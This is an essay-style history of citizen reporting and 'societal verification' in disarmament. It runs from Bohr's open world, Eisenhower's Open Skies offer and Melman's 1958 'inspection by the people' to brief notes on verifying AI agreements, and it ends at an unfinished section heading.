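# Inspection by the people: citizen reporting and societal verification in disarmament, from the 1950s to AI treaties

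## What it means for citizens to verify a treaty

In disarmament, citizen reporting means telling an outside authority about a suspected breach of an arms treaty in one's own country. Governments normally reserve the checking of such treaties for themselves and international inspectors. Since the 1950s, a small number of scientists, engineers and lawyers have argued that the public should help, and that the law should protect anyone who does. Seymour Melman of Columbia University called this "inspection by the people" in 1958, and expected ordinary people to see reporting as a moral obligation. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project, revived the idea after the Cold War as "societal verification", but no major arms treaty has relied on it.

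The idea has returned with artificial intelligence (AI) because research on the most advanced systems leaves few physical traces and few people can advance it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that these people number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and lists whistleblowers first among ways to find a secret AI project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblower programmes among six possible layers of checking.

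### What verification is for

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties to a treaty are keeping it. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), divides the work of verification into detection, deterrence and confidence-building.

The usual standard for verifying a treaty allows some violations to go undetected. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has in the past called a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. Monitoring that meets this standard can miss a few miscounted launchers, but it should detect a secret missile force.

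Deterrence requires even less. A government that plans an evasion (a secret attempt to break a treaty while appearing to keep it) cannot know whether or how soon anyone will catch it, and UNIDIR argues that every additional source of information adds to that doubt. That doubt doesn't deter a government that doesn't mind getting caught. Confidence-building gives honest parties a regular, official way to show that they are keeping their word. A party that is cheating can abuse it by passing the inspections and then pointing to the clean result.

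Gathering facts and judging them are separate parts of verifying a treaty. *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), a report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit group, uses "monitoring" only for the gathering and treats the judgment as a political act. The test-ban talks of early 1963, which Daley (2026) retells in *Proving the Negative*, show why. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each government had based its number on how much doubt it would accept, not on a seismologist's calculation. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that called for inspectors. Citizens who send in reports therefore supply evidence, while governments or the inspectorate, the international body that receives reports, inspects and judges compliance, reach the verdict.

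### Where inspecting objects falls short

Most verification involves examining physical objects. Satellites photograph missile silos, states hand over lists of what they own, and inspectors visit to count. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) traces how these methods expanded. The American–Soviet treaties of the 1970s depended entirely on national technical means, a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote methods. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles added visits to bases.

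Counting can verify only the items a state has declared. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays civilian, had concentrated on declared material in declared buildings. In 1991 Iraq turned out to have a clandestine weapons programme outside those buildings. In the same decade, after South Africa had voluntarily dismantled its nuclear weapons, the IAEA had to satisfy itself that the country's account of the programme left nothing out. Mayhew and colleagues describe this as the difference between correctness and completeness. An inspector can find every number on a declaration accurate and still know nothing about what the declaration omits. South Africa gave the inspectors access to any place at any time, which few governments have offered.

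How much a hidden item matters depends on the treaty. Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, estimated that checks which are 90 to 95 per cent effective would be enough for other weapons, but that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would need something very close to 100, because a state that kept even a few bombs could blackmail everyone else. He does not derive these figures, and they are best read as a rule of thumb. UNIDIR argues that a complete ban is nearly always easier to check than a limit, since finding a forbidden missile anywhere proves a breach. Both can be right, because violations of a ban are easier to recognize but more serious if missed.

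Inspectors can also see an object clearly and still not know what it is for. A fermenter, in Daley's example, may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Almost all technology is "dual use", with both civilian and military applications, so the label alone explains little. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) distinguish technologies by how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. If the two versions look alike, inspectors need closer access. But if the technology is also widely used, that access exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty, so the host government refuses.

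Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 military technologies and found that where both problems were present, as with drones, cyber weapons and space systems, states had almost always failed to reach arms control agreements. They don't claim that technology alone determines the outcome, and a pattern across 24 cases could hardly show that it does. But the trade-off they describe is familiar to anyone who has hosted an inspection. The usual remedies, such as covering equipment, switching off a computer or agreeing on a route in advance, secure the host's consent by letting the inspector see less.

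A weapon passes through research and development, then testing, production and deployment. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, an article in the *Cornell International Law Journal*, observed that conventional methods concentrate on tests and deployed weapons, which instruments can often detect from far away. No conceivable number of inspectors could search every building that might hold a laboratory or workshop. But laboratories and workshops need staff, who know something about the work they are doing and could report it.

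### Four activities under one name

Rotblat defined societal verification broadly, as non-technological monitoring that involves "the whole community, or broad groups of it". The term has come to cover at least four different activities.

The oldest form of citizen verification is a duty on every citizen to report. Anyone, whether a lorry driver or a physicist, would tell an international inspectorate what they had come across at work or near home. Rotblat wanted each country in a treaty to write both the right and the duty to report into its own law, so that telling a foreign body about a secret arsenal would become a legal duty instead of treason.

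Whistleblowing relies on far fewer people, but they know far more about the programme. An insider is someone whose work gives them direct knowledge of a programme, and a whistleblower is an insider who deliberately discloses wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, which could again be the inspectorate. Rotblat also imagined watchdog organizations of scientists, which would keep a register of colleagues and notice when one of them changed jobs or stopped publishing. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) distinguishes these insiders from citizens outside the weapons complex, who might see construction, transport or effects on the land around a plant. The two roles overlap in practice, since an engineer with a legal duty to report would be acting as both a citizen and a whistleblower.

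Campaign groups work in the open. The standard example is Landmine Monitor, a worldwide consortium of non-governmental organizations that follows the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Its researchers track what each state is doing, including states that have not joined the treaty, and the consortium reports annually to the treaty's member governments and the public. Such groups can publish at once and don't have to be as cautious as diplomats. UNIDIR warns that their information may be inaccurate or incomplete because they rely almost entirely on open sources.

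The newest activity, collecting public or crowdsourced data, may not need an informant. An analyst can combine a photograph somebody posted with a commercial satellite image, and the photographer may never have heard of the treaty. In NTI's version, states and international organizations receive the material and add it to their own evidence, though outside analysts also publish their findings in the press. NTI allows asking people to produce new data but rules out "the tasking of citizens to become whistleblowers or amateur spies".

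That exclusion removes most of what Melman and Rotblat had in mind, so the shared label can mislead. A whistleblower, or a citizen under a duty to report, tells an outsider what their own government wants to hide, while an analyst with a satellite image usually studies another government. Al-Sayed and colleagues note that most of these analysts are based in the United States and Western Europe, and that they focus much of their effort on countries that American and allied leaders already distrust. They argue that holding one's own government to account is essential for a follower of Rotblat. Evidence for one activity therefore doesn't automatically apply to another, and researchers' ability to count minefields is no reason to think that a weapons engineer will write to an inspectorate.

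### Portnoy's four conditions

What would have to be true for such a letter to do any good? Portnoy set out four conditions, and credited the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung with a similar list from 1967:

1. Enough people must be willing to report.
2. They must have a safe channel to the authority that takes the reports.
3. They must learn of a violation and recognize it as one.
4. The authority must be able to check whether a report is true.

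Suppose a treaty has abolished long-range missiles, and a machinist in a member country works for a firm that makes industrial pumps. One day her foreman hands her a drawing for a ring in a heat-resistant alloy, with a much finer tolerance than any pump needs. The drawing doesn't name a customer, and the foreman asks her to keep the job out of the order book.

She may approve of the treaty and still say nothing. Portnoy thought willingness was the hardest of the four to establish, and doubted that a law against silence would do much. Even if the treaty tells her to speak, doing nothing is easier when her government plainly wants her quiet. He put more faith in persuading people beforehand that the treaty served their country and themselves. That is plausible, but it depends on the treaty staying popular, since a machinist who believes the other side cheated first will probably make the ring.

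If she does decide to write, the letter has to arrive, and the police must not trace it to her. Portnoy required that the authority be able to test its channel constantly. He thought the international post would do, because the authority could send itself trial letters from all over the country and treat a missing one as evidence of a violation. These trials would not show whether someone had read the mail on the way.

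Her case is weakest on recognition. The ring could belong to a missile or to a rocket that launches weather satellites, and she has seen one drawing out of thousands. Secret programmes make recognition harder through compartmentalization, which means dividing work so that each person knows only a part and may not grasp its purpose. Supporters of popular inspection often pointed out that even the fairly simple V-2 rocket of the Second World War had more than 80,000 parts, far too many for a government to keep every possible informant out of the factory. Portnoy objected that many more people handle a part than know what it is for. As a remedy, he proposed that the authority advertise in technical journals, describing the processes, dimensions and strengths that point to forbidden work.

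Portnoy argued that the size of the violation matters too. Neither superpower could build enough missiles to upset a balance of well over a thousand on each side without many thousands of its citizens knowing, but three or four warheads small enough for a suitcase might need only a small cabal. Rotblat disagreed, saying that even a concealed nuclear arsenal requires many people with specialized skills. If Portnoy is right, technical checks are least adequate when a treaty allows no weapons at all and a handful would matter, and a violation that small is also the kind the fewest people would know about.

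The inspectorate has the machinist's letter about a ring. It may also have hundreds of others, some from honest people who are mistaken and some from a government that hopes to bury the true reports. Portnoy was reassured by the record of the European Commission on Human Rights, which had received over 4,600 applications since 1953. It rejected about 95 per cent without asking the accused government for a reply, and sent about 18 cases on to higher bodies. The comparison makes sorting reports look a little easier than it would be, because people who complain of their own treatment can usually supply the facts, while the machinist has only a dimension and a suspicion. Rotblat wanted the authority to disregard anonymous reports and look into the sender's good faith before acting. That would make checking easier, but the machinist would have to sign her name, so it would help meet the fourth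 condition while making the second harder to meet.

The conditions matter to different degrees for the other activities. A campaign group is willing by definition and publishes openly, so nearly all the difficulty is in finding things out and getting them right. With crowdsourced data, the hard part is checking it.

A reporting scheme does not need most people to pass the test. Rotblat pointed out that a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation, and a government that fears those few may decide not to cheat even if nobody would in fact have reported it. It is much harder to use such a scheme to build confidence that a country is complying. If a year passes without reports, the country may be keeping the treaty, or everyone who knew of a violation may have been too frightened to write, and the inspectorate would need other evidence to tell which.

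## Proposals for an open world and open skies, 1944 to 1960

A year without citizen reports would be easier to interpret in a country where foreigners could travel freely, read the local newspapers and ask what a factory makes. Some of the earliest thinking about nuclear arms control began from the idea that governments would never control the new weapons until they stopped keeping so much secret. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr pressed this idea on Western leaders from 1944. President Dwight Eisenhower's Open Skies offer of 1955 was much narrower, covering only military blueprints and aerial photographs. Neither man asked citizens to report anything, but anyone who proposes citizen reporting has to consider whether people in a closed country could report safely and whether people in an open one would need to.

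### Why Bohr put openness before control

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, and in England he learned how far the American–British atomic bomb project had progressed. He joined it, but he worried about what would come after the war. In *Open Letter to the United Nations*, Bohr (1950) published long extracts from the memorandum he had given President Franklin Roosevelt in 1944. He pointed out that the project had turned out smaller than one might have expected, and that new ways of producing the explosive material kept appearing. He feared a race between nations working in secret, and thought that "no kind of customary measures" would prevent it. He believed that preventing it would require openness about industry, including military preparations. He accepted that no government would concede this without a guarantee of common security.

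In March 1945 Bohr specified that everyone should have full access to scientific discoveries and that every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, should be open to international control. He thought inspection would be manageable if inspectors had the right to enter, because making the explosive material requires such distinctive facilities. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory where the bomb was built, later explained in The New York Review of Books that Bohr meant to leave personal privacy alone, but that anything that might threaten the security of the world would have to be public.

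At this stage Bohr treated openness as one part of a bargain about control. By 1948 he put it first. The United Nations talks on atomic energy had made no progress, and he blamed distrust. Governments that knew so little about each other, he thought, would not agree on how to inspect each other. In a memorandum for George Marshall, the American Secretary of State, he urged the United States to offer immediate openness on a mutual basis. Each country would give access to information "of any kind desired" about its conditions and developments, well beyond information about weapons.

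Openness is supposed to create trust, but a government needs some trust before it lets foreigners look around. To get around this, Bohr proposed that the countries with a lead in atomic technology make the offer, since they had the most valuable information to share. He thought the offer would do good even if nobody accepted it, because a refusal would amount to admitting a "lack of confidence in the strength of their own cause". This is the weakest step in his argument, because it assumes that a government hides only what would discredit it. A government may also want to hide military weakness, such as how few bombers it has.

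Openness about dangerous technology also carries a risk, since more countries may learn how to build it. At the Open World Conference (2025), held in Copenhagen to reconsider Bohr's letter, Ole Wæver argued that one has to ask separately for each field, whether nuclear physics or artificial intelligence, if the danger grows when more people have the knowledge or shrinks when everyone can see what the others are doing.

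### How Bohr's audiences responded

Aaserud (2006), in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, considers Bohr's meeting with Winston Churchill on 16 May 1944 a disaster. Churchill was preparing the Normandy landings and seems hardly to have let Bohr explain himself. Roosevelt met Bohr on 26 August, was warm, and promised to take the matter up with Churchill.

When Roosevelt and Churchill met in September 1944, they initialled a note rejecting any suggestion of informing the world about the bomb. The note, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill wrote to his science adviser that Bohr "ought to be confined". Oppenheimer thought the two leaders had misunderstood Bohr's proposal. Bohr had wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to talk privately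 to Stalin about the future, and to tell the public only later, if they reached an understanding.

The grounds for suspicion were thin. The Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza had written to invite Bohr to Moscow, and Bohr had discussed the bomb with Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who had no clearance. But Aaserud notes that Bohr wrote his reply to Kapitza together with the British Secret Service. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, recorded in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944, Atomic Archive) that he and General Groves, the head of the bomb project, saw little danger of an indiscretion. Bohr had only advised his own side, through private channels, to talk to an ally, and had told no foreign power anything. Churchill still wanted to lock him up, and an insider who wrote to an international inspectorate would be going much further than Bohr had.

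Marshall gave Bohr a long hearing in 1948. Bohr hoped Marshall would tell the United Nations that America was ready to do away with secrets, but according to Oppenheimer he did not. Bohr made his case public in a letter on 9 June 1950, at a very bad time. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb, the United States had decided to try for a hydrogen bomb, and the Korean War began 16 days later. *Scientist Warns of Danger of Atomic Deadlock*, a wire report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, described the letter as a call for "a free exchange of scientific information", which was a small part of what Bohr wanted. Bohr also did not make allies easily. He refused to join the Stockholm appeal, a petition to abolish nuclear weapons, because it did not start from openness.

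Soviet readers had no Russian text of the letter until a Soviet physics journal printed it 35 years later. In *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*, Suvorov (1985) praised Bohr's alarm but called his remedy, an open world, contrary to capitalism, which depends on trade secrets. Suvorov argued that one was possible only among socialist countries.

Oppenheimer knew of nothing about Stalin that gave "any shred of hope" that an early approach would have changed Soviet policy. Better evidence for Bohr comes from 1986 to 1989, when Evgeny Velikhov, Mikhail Gorbachev's adviser on nuclear arms control, got Soviet military sites opened to foreign visitors. The American physicist Frank von Hippel, who took part in most of these visits, described them at the Open World Conference. American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site, which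 restarted the talks that led to the 1996 test-ban treaty. Another group inspected a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated a treaty, and the Soviet Union later dismantled it. At Sary Shagan, visitors examined a laser that the Pentagon had wrongly believed could destroy satellites.

Von Hippel concludes that Bohr was right about serious nuclear disarmament. The visits support Bohr's view that openness helps once a government wants an agreement, but they are much weaker evidence that an offer of openness could have made Stalin want one. Some kinds of arms control are also possible without an open society. The superpowers signed the missile treaties of the 1970s while the Soviet Union was still closed, and checked compliance by satellite.

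### Eisenhower's offer at Geneva

Eisenhower met the Soviet, British and French leaders at Geneva in July 1955. In his speech of 21 July, which the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference* reproduces in full, he admitted that American experts had found no inspection method that could confirm a country had eliminated its nuclear weapons. Many disarmament proposals therefore included commitments that no one could fully verify.

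So Eisenhower made a smaller proposal, that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments", from one end of each country to the other. Each would then let the other photograph its territory from the air and take the pictures home to study. He wanted to guard against a surprise attack, and hoped that the resulting calm would make possible a fuller system of inspection and then arms reductions.

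A week later Eisenhower told his National Security Council that the exchange did not include the designs of nuclear weapons. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) also records Secretary of State John Foster Dulles's response to Senator Knowland, who had imagined hundreds of Soviet planes bombing America during their "peaceful" reconnaissance. Dulles replied that the flights might need only a few aircraft.

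Nikita Khrushchev gave the Soviet answer at the buffet the same evening, and Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, recorded his reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev told Eisenhower that the flights would only let the two intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had, while leaving every weapon in place, and that the right way to reduce tension was to reduce arms. Eisenhower remarked to Marshal Zhukov that during the war he would have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev replied that this was true in time of war.

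Khrushchev also called the offer propaganda. It was popular, and Arms Control Association's *Open Skies Treaty* credits it with some of the highest approval ratings of Eisenhower's presidency. But Eisenhower kept pursuing it, and agreed to accept the Soviet plan for ground inspectors if the Soviet Union accepted flights. In November 1955 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said his government might consider aerial photography, but only in the final stage of disarmament. In August 1957 the West offered to open all of the United States and Canada in exchange for all of the Soviet Union, or to start with the Arctic. Papers Past's *West's Plan on Arms* reports that the Soviet delegate found grounds for "surprise and misgiving" in the offer.

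### The case for refusing

The Soviet charge of espionage is stronger than it sounds, and Eisenhower partly conceded it. In *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R.*, Eisenhower (1956) noted that Moscow had rejected the plan as an intelligence operation and answered that "surely that kind of intelligence is desirable and necessary". The two sides agreed on what the flights would collect but disagreed about who would gain from it.

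In 1955 far more American bombers could reach the Soviet Union than Soviet bombers could reach the United States. Soviet secrecy hid this gap and even made the Soviet Union appear to be ahead. That May, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, Soviet disclosures had persuaded people in Washington that America itself was now vulnerable to air attack. Full photographic coverage would have shown that the Soviet Union was behind. The same report placed America's real strength in its forward air bases in Europe and Asia, but Eisenhower's offer, as worded, covered only the two countries' own territory. The Soviet Union would have exposed most of its forces, while the American bases closest to its borders would not have been covered.

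Dulles unintentionally completed the argument when he told the National Security Council that no state would start a nuclear war unless it was certain of escaping a retaliatory blow. An attacker could gain that certainty by knowing where every enemy bomber was parked. A side with few bombers was therefore partly protected by the attacker's ignorance of where they were, and photographs that reassured Washington would also have shown it what to target.

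In May 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The State Department first claimed that the aircraft had crossed the border by accident. In *Summit Conference Statement*, Khrushchev (1960) noted that Eisenhower had since confirmed such flights as deliberate policy. The flights made the Soviet reading of the 1955 offer easy to believe, but they don't show that the offer was insincere. A president who wanted to prevent surprise attacks had reason both to ask for permission to fly and to fly without it. Marquardt argues more broadly that the United States has routinely used calls for military transparency to discipline its rivals, and has raised tension by doing so.

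Still, secrecy also hurt the Soviet Union. A bluff about bombers protects a country only while its rival believes the bluff, and a rival that believes it builds more bombers. Refusing the flights was a reasonable choice for a weak power expecting an attack, but a poor way to get the other side to stop arming.

### The treaty of 1992

Jones (2014) recounts in *Open Skies* that later presidents shelved the idea until George H. W. Bush revived it in 1989. By then, reconnaissance satellites had long provided both superpowers with much of the imagery Eisenhower had wanted. According to The New Republic's *Keep American Skies Open to Russia*, 27 countries signed the Treaty on Open Skies in 1992, and it took effect in 2002 and had 34 members by 2019. The treaty let members fly unarmed aircraft, carrying only permitted sensors, over one another's territory at short notice. Host-country officials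 flew on board, and other members could obtain the pictures.

The United States announced its withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty in May 2020 and left that November. Critics such as Responsible Statecraft (2020) warned that the country would lose credibility with its allies, many of whom had no comparable satellites. Russia left in December 2021, so the treaty no longer covers either of the countries for which Eisenhower devised the idea. The Fulcrum considers a replacement on that scale unlikely in the near term and reports a dispute over whether one is needed. Satellites can take the pictures, but they do not replace the gesture of openness a government makes by letting in a rival's plane.

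### Open territory and free speech

These flights did not make citizens any freer to talk. Under Eisenhower's plan, American aircraft could have photographed the roof of the machinist's pump factory every week, and she could still have gone to prison for writing to the people who developed the film. The Geneva conference dealt with inspection and contact between citizens separately. The State Department's *Editorial Note* shows that a freer flow of news, the circulation of books and visits between citizens came up under the heading of East–West contacts. Dulles told the National Security Council that the leaders had spent too little time on these topics for him to judge the Soviet view. The Americans had stressed information and books, while the Russians privately preferred exchanges of people, which a government can supervise more easily.

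Bohr wanted his open world to include both foreign access to military plants and free discussion across all borders. But he saw openness as something nations grant one another, and he preferred to pursue it in confidential talks with statesmen. In his letter, he did not propose that individuals who know about a hidden plant should have a duty to report it, an address to write to or any protection.

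Citizen reporting needs less openness than Bohr asked for. Portnoy's conditions could in principle hold in a country with a censored press, if letters reached the inspectorate and people knew what the treaty forbade. But a government that punishes every other kind of disclosure would have trouble convincing people that it would not punish this one, and the machinist would have to risk her freedom by trusting that promise. Some wider liberty, such as courts that sometimes rule against the police, would give her a reason to trust it.

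Full openness might make her letter unnecessary under an honest government, since inspectors could go and look. But a government that means to cheat will open everything except the workshop that matters, and a photograph of the roof won't reveal what the ring is for. Her report is most useful in a country where the government can still hide something but her letter can reach the inspectorate. Openness also makes the absence of letters more informative. Where people complain about their government in public every day, a year without complaints about treaty violations is at least some evidence that the government is keeping the treaty, whereas in the Soviet Union of 1955 it would have been almost no evidence.

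## The Columbia study and inspection by the people, 1958

The aerial photographs Eisenhower offered at Geneva would have shown very little of an underground missile force. Walter Levison, who examined aerial inspection for a study at Columbia University, compared the search for buried launching sites to looking for manhole covers from 50,000 feet. Seymour Melman, who began the study in January 1957, wanted to know which methods could catch a government secretly building such missiles. He found gaps in every method he examined, and came to think that the workers who would have to build the missiles were best placed to fill those gaps.

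Melman (1958) published the results in *Inspection for Disarmament*, along with 18 papers by specialists in subjects from rocket fuels to psychology. Christopher Wright, who compiled a bibliography for Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), called the book the first major published assessment of what inspection could do technically. Lewis Bohn, another American analyst, had independently come up with a similar plan for citizens to report violations.

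### The question and the test country

Melman left diplomacy aside and assumed that governments wanted to ban the production of all major weapons and would sign such a ban if they were satisfied that nobody could easily break it. He chose such a broad ban to test inspection under severe conditions. He called inspection "workable" if it made evasion extremely difficult. He thought that no system could guarantee perfect compliance, but that ending the arms race would be worth the remaining risk.

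He used the United States as the test country. He assumed that every country in the agreement would have to accept the same inspection, so Americans needed to know what it would involve before they proposed it to the world. The United States was also hard to search, with a large population and an intricate network of factories and transport. But unlike the Soviet Union, it published detailed industrial statistics, and Americans had much less training in keeping secrets than Soviet citizens did. These differences matter far more to a method that relies on people speaking up than to a seismograph, so the United States was an easier test of citizen reporting than the Soviet Union would have been.

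None of the contributors used secret information. Melman believed this made his conclusions cautious, since engineers who knew the classified designs might see more places to detect cheating. He admitted they might also see ways to evade detection at the places he had found.

### What inspectors would find and miss

Weapons tests were the easiest activity to police. Jay Orear reckoned that monitoring stations would detect any nuclear blast within 300 miles that was appreciably larger than the biggest conventional bombs of the Second World War. He thought this was true even of underground explosions, which the 1963 treaty did not cover. D. G. Brennan thought a radar network about as dense as Orear's network of stations would make it virtually impossible to launch a long-range rocket in secret.

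Factories were harder to inspect. Inspectors could watch the few plants with the machines to make a long-range missile's gyroscopes, which had some parts accurate to millionths of an inch. But the guidance electronics and most of the fuels came from ordinary commercial components and chemicals. Government accounts were not much help either. Jesse Burkhead estimated that American officials could readily hide up to $100 million in the federal budget, and larger sums with more difficulty. Melman put the direct cost of a secret missile force at $400 million to $800 million over two years, and thought a government could hide that too.

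The largest gap concerned weapons that already existed. A government could declare 500 warheads and hide another 50. Cyrus Derman and Morton Klein tried to estimate a factory's past output from its records of what it had consumed, such as water or electric power. They tested the method at a plant in the American Midwest that made a precision motor-driven product, and found that the error could well be too large for checking a declared stock of weapons. One reason was that the plant had become steadily more productive, so the same amount of electricity did not correspond to the same number of products each year. Melman called the problem "substantially unsolved".

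Melman asked three teams to plan how to evade inspection. They found that producing intricate weapons in secret would be very difficult. One team thought that hiding finished weapons before inspection began was more likely to work, and Melman agreed.

Melman also looked for cases in which people had made arms despite inspection, and found precedents in Weimar Germany and the Jewish underground army in Palestine under British rule. In Palestine the British could search houses under curfew and stop road traffic, but they found no more than one per cent of the illegal arms. Much of the population supported and shielded the people making the weapons. Melman concluded that a government with such support could largely defeat inspectors who watched products, materials and machines but got no information from the people doing the work.

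Hiring more inspectors would have been expensive, and even the force Melman estimated could not have looked inside every workshop. For the United States alone, his estimates add up to between about 15,000 and 31,000 field staff, not counting administrators, for aircraft, explosives, electronics and other plants, as well as mines, reactors and monitoring stations.

### The labour behind a secret missile force

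What a cheating government could not do without was workers. Melman supposed that it would want 200 to 400 large missiles, enough to devastate any of the world's larger countries if about half of them arrived. An intercontinental missile cost about $2 million in quantity production, leaving out research, new factories and the warhead. He converted that price into labour at $5 an hour, a rate that included overheads:

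- $2,000,000 ÷ $5 an hour = 400,000 man-hours for each missile
- 400,000 man-hours ÷ 2,000 hours in a working year = 200 man-years for each missile
- 200 man-years × 200 missiles = 40,000 man-years
- 200 man-years × 400 missiles = 80,000 man-years

Melman expected the conspirators to allow themselves about two years. They could hardly do the work faster, and if they feared an attack they would not want to wait longer. On that schedule they would need 20,000 to 40,000 people working full time. Each missile had 20,000 to 30,000 parts, so the workforce would have to include almost every skilled industrial trade as well as scientists and engineers.

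These figures are sound as an order of magnitude, but they count many people who would have nothing to report. Melman divided the whole price by an hourly rate, so his man-years include the labour that went into the raw materials and the electricity. The total covers a stoker at a power station as well as the fitter who bolts on the engine, though only the fitter could report anything useful. The estimate is also limited to new production. Melman thought that hiding or installing existing weapons, the kind of evasion he considered most likely to succeed, would take many people too, but he gave no number for them.

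### How inspection by the people would work

Melman wanted the disarmament agreement to explicitly require citizens of every participating country to report violations to the international inspectorate. The sociologist William Evan, his colleague at Columbia, pointed out that this was unusual because international agreements normally bind governments. This one would give individuals duties to an authority above their own state and ask them to put loyalty to mankind above loyalty to the nation when peace was at stake.

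The inspectorate would have to explain this to the public. Melman proposed that the agreement guarantee it a minimum of radio and television time and newspaper space, and that inspectors take part in university work in the countries where they were stationed. They would teach that the agreement protected mankind from mutual extermination and that breaking it was therefore a crime against humanity. They would also publicize the signs of forbidden work, as Portnoy later proposed. Melman's signs included certain kinds of accident. Such an announcement might have made the machinist suspicious of the ring that puzzled her. It would also have brought in false alarms from people who made parts for jet engines.

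Melman chose the ordinary post for the replies, and he was the first to propose the trial letters that Portnoy later recommended. He suggested using the chemistry of inks, papers and adhesives to design test envelopes that would reveal tampering as well as missing letters. But the machinist would use an envelope from a shop, and a censor who learned to recognize the inspectorate's envelopes could leave them alone and open hers.

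Anyone who reported secret production would automatically have the inspectorate's protection, which could include temporary security at home and help in moving to another country. Melman also thought that courts outside the existing national systems might have to try violators. This is the least developed part of his design. He left the legal questions to lawyers, and he did not explain how foreign inspectors would stop the police from reaching an informant at home or how a family would leave a country whose government had closed the border.

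Inspectors would use citizens' letters to decide where to look, but they would still have to investigate. Melman insisted that they have unrestricted access to places and people, because no method of inspection would succeed without a right to follow up suspicious evidence.

### The arithmetic of a single report

Melman argued that because a secret programme needs so many people, a single defector would be enough to reveal it. He gave no probabilities, but a short calculation shows what the claim depends on.

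Let n be the number of people who know about the violation and recognize it as one, and let p be the chance that any one of them reports it before the weapons are ready. Each person stays silent with probability 1 − p. If they all decide independently, the chance that everybody stays silent is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At Melman's lower figure of 40,000 man-years, a government that spread the work over four years, twice as long as he allowed, would need 10,000 workers. If all of them understood what they were making, a p of about 0.03 per cent, or three willing workers in every 10,000, would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one report. On Melman's two-year schedule, the government would need 20,000 workers, and half that p would give the same chance.

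Secrets that were exposed offer a rough check on the 0.03 per cent figure. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses a related formula to estimate how often people leak, based on three cases: the US National Security Agency's surveillance of internet users, the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld penicillin from men with syphilis, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The estimates run from about 4 to 245 leaks a year for every million people in on the secret. The 0.03 per cent in the example, spread over four years, comes to 75 a year per million, which is within that range.

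However, the range is too wide to settle much. For 10,000 people over four years, the lowest rate gives about a 15 per cent chance of a leak and the highest gives more than 99 per cent. Grimes deliberately used high estimates of how many people knew each secret, which makes the rates too low. But he could only use secrets that had come out, and leaving out those that people kept makes the rates too high. His model also covers both accidental and deliberate disclosures.

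Compartmentalization reduces n, because fewer workers know what they are making. Melman knew that American firms often gave people work without telling them its purpose, and that the wartime atomic bomb project had done the same on a huge scale. If only 500 of the 10,000 workers understand that they are building missiles, the same p of 0.03 per cent gives a 14 per cent chance of a report instead of 95 per cent. To get back to 95 per cent, each of the 500 would have to be 20 times as likely to write. Publishing the signs of forbidden work would raise n by helping some of the other 9,500 recognize it. Melman also wanted governments to give the inspectorate a list of every place where they kept work confidential for any reason, so that secrecy at an unlisted site would look suspicious.

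The inspectorate also has to believe the letter. If it recognizes only one in ten of the true reports among the mistaken ones, the effective p falls to a tenth, and the chance of discovery with 10,000 informed workers falls from 95 per cent to 26 per cent.

The assumption that people decide independently is the weakest part of the calculation. Whoever runs a secret programme chooses its workers, and those workers live under the same police. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody in the workforce would ever report, because they all believe in the project or are all afraid. Otherwise, each worker has a 0.06 per cent chance of reporting. The average is still 0.03 per cent, but the chance of at least one report drops from 95 per cent to about 50. Adding another 10,000 people would hardly raise it, because they would also stay silent if the rest of the workforce did so out of shared belief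 or fear.

Melman saw this danger but did not quantify it. He wrote of an "evasion mentality", in which people regard secret rearmament as natural and even praiseworthy. He also recognized that a government that ruled by terror might keep people silent about a programme they resented. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, writing in Daedalus, agreed that hardly any inspection scheme would succeed against a population united in deceiving the inspectors.

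Loyalty within a workplace can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Bergemann and Aven (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, analysed a survey of 42,020 American federal employees and ran a separate experiment with imagined cases. People in close-knit groups were less likely to report a fellow member but more likely to report someone outside the group. Workers in a close-knit missile workshop might therefore protect their foreman but report the ministry that had forced the work on them. The federal employees were dealing with ordinary misconduct, however, and a worker facing a charge of treason would have much more to fear.

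### Evan's poll in six countries

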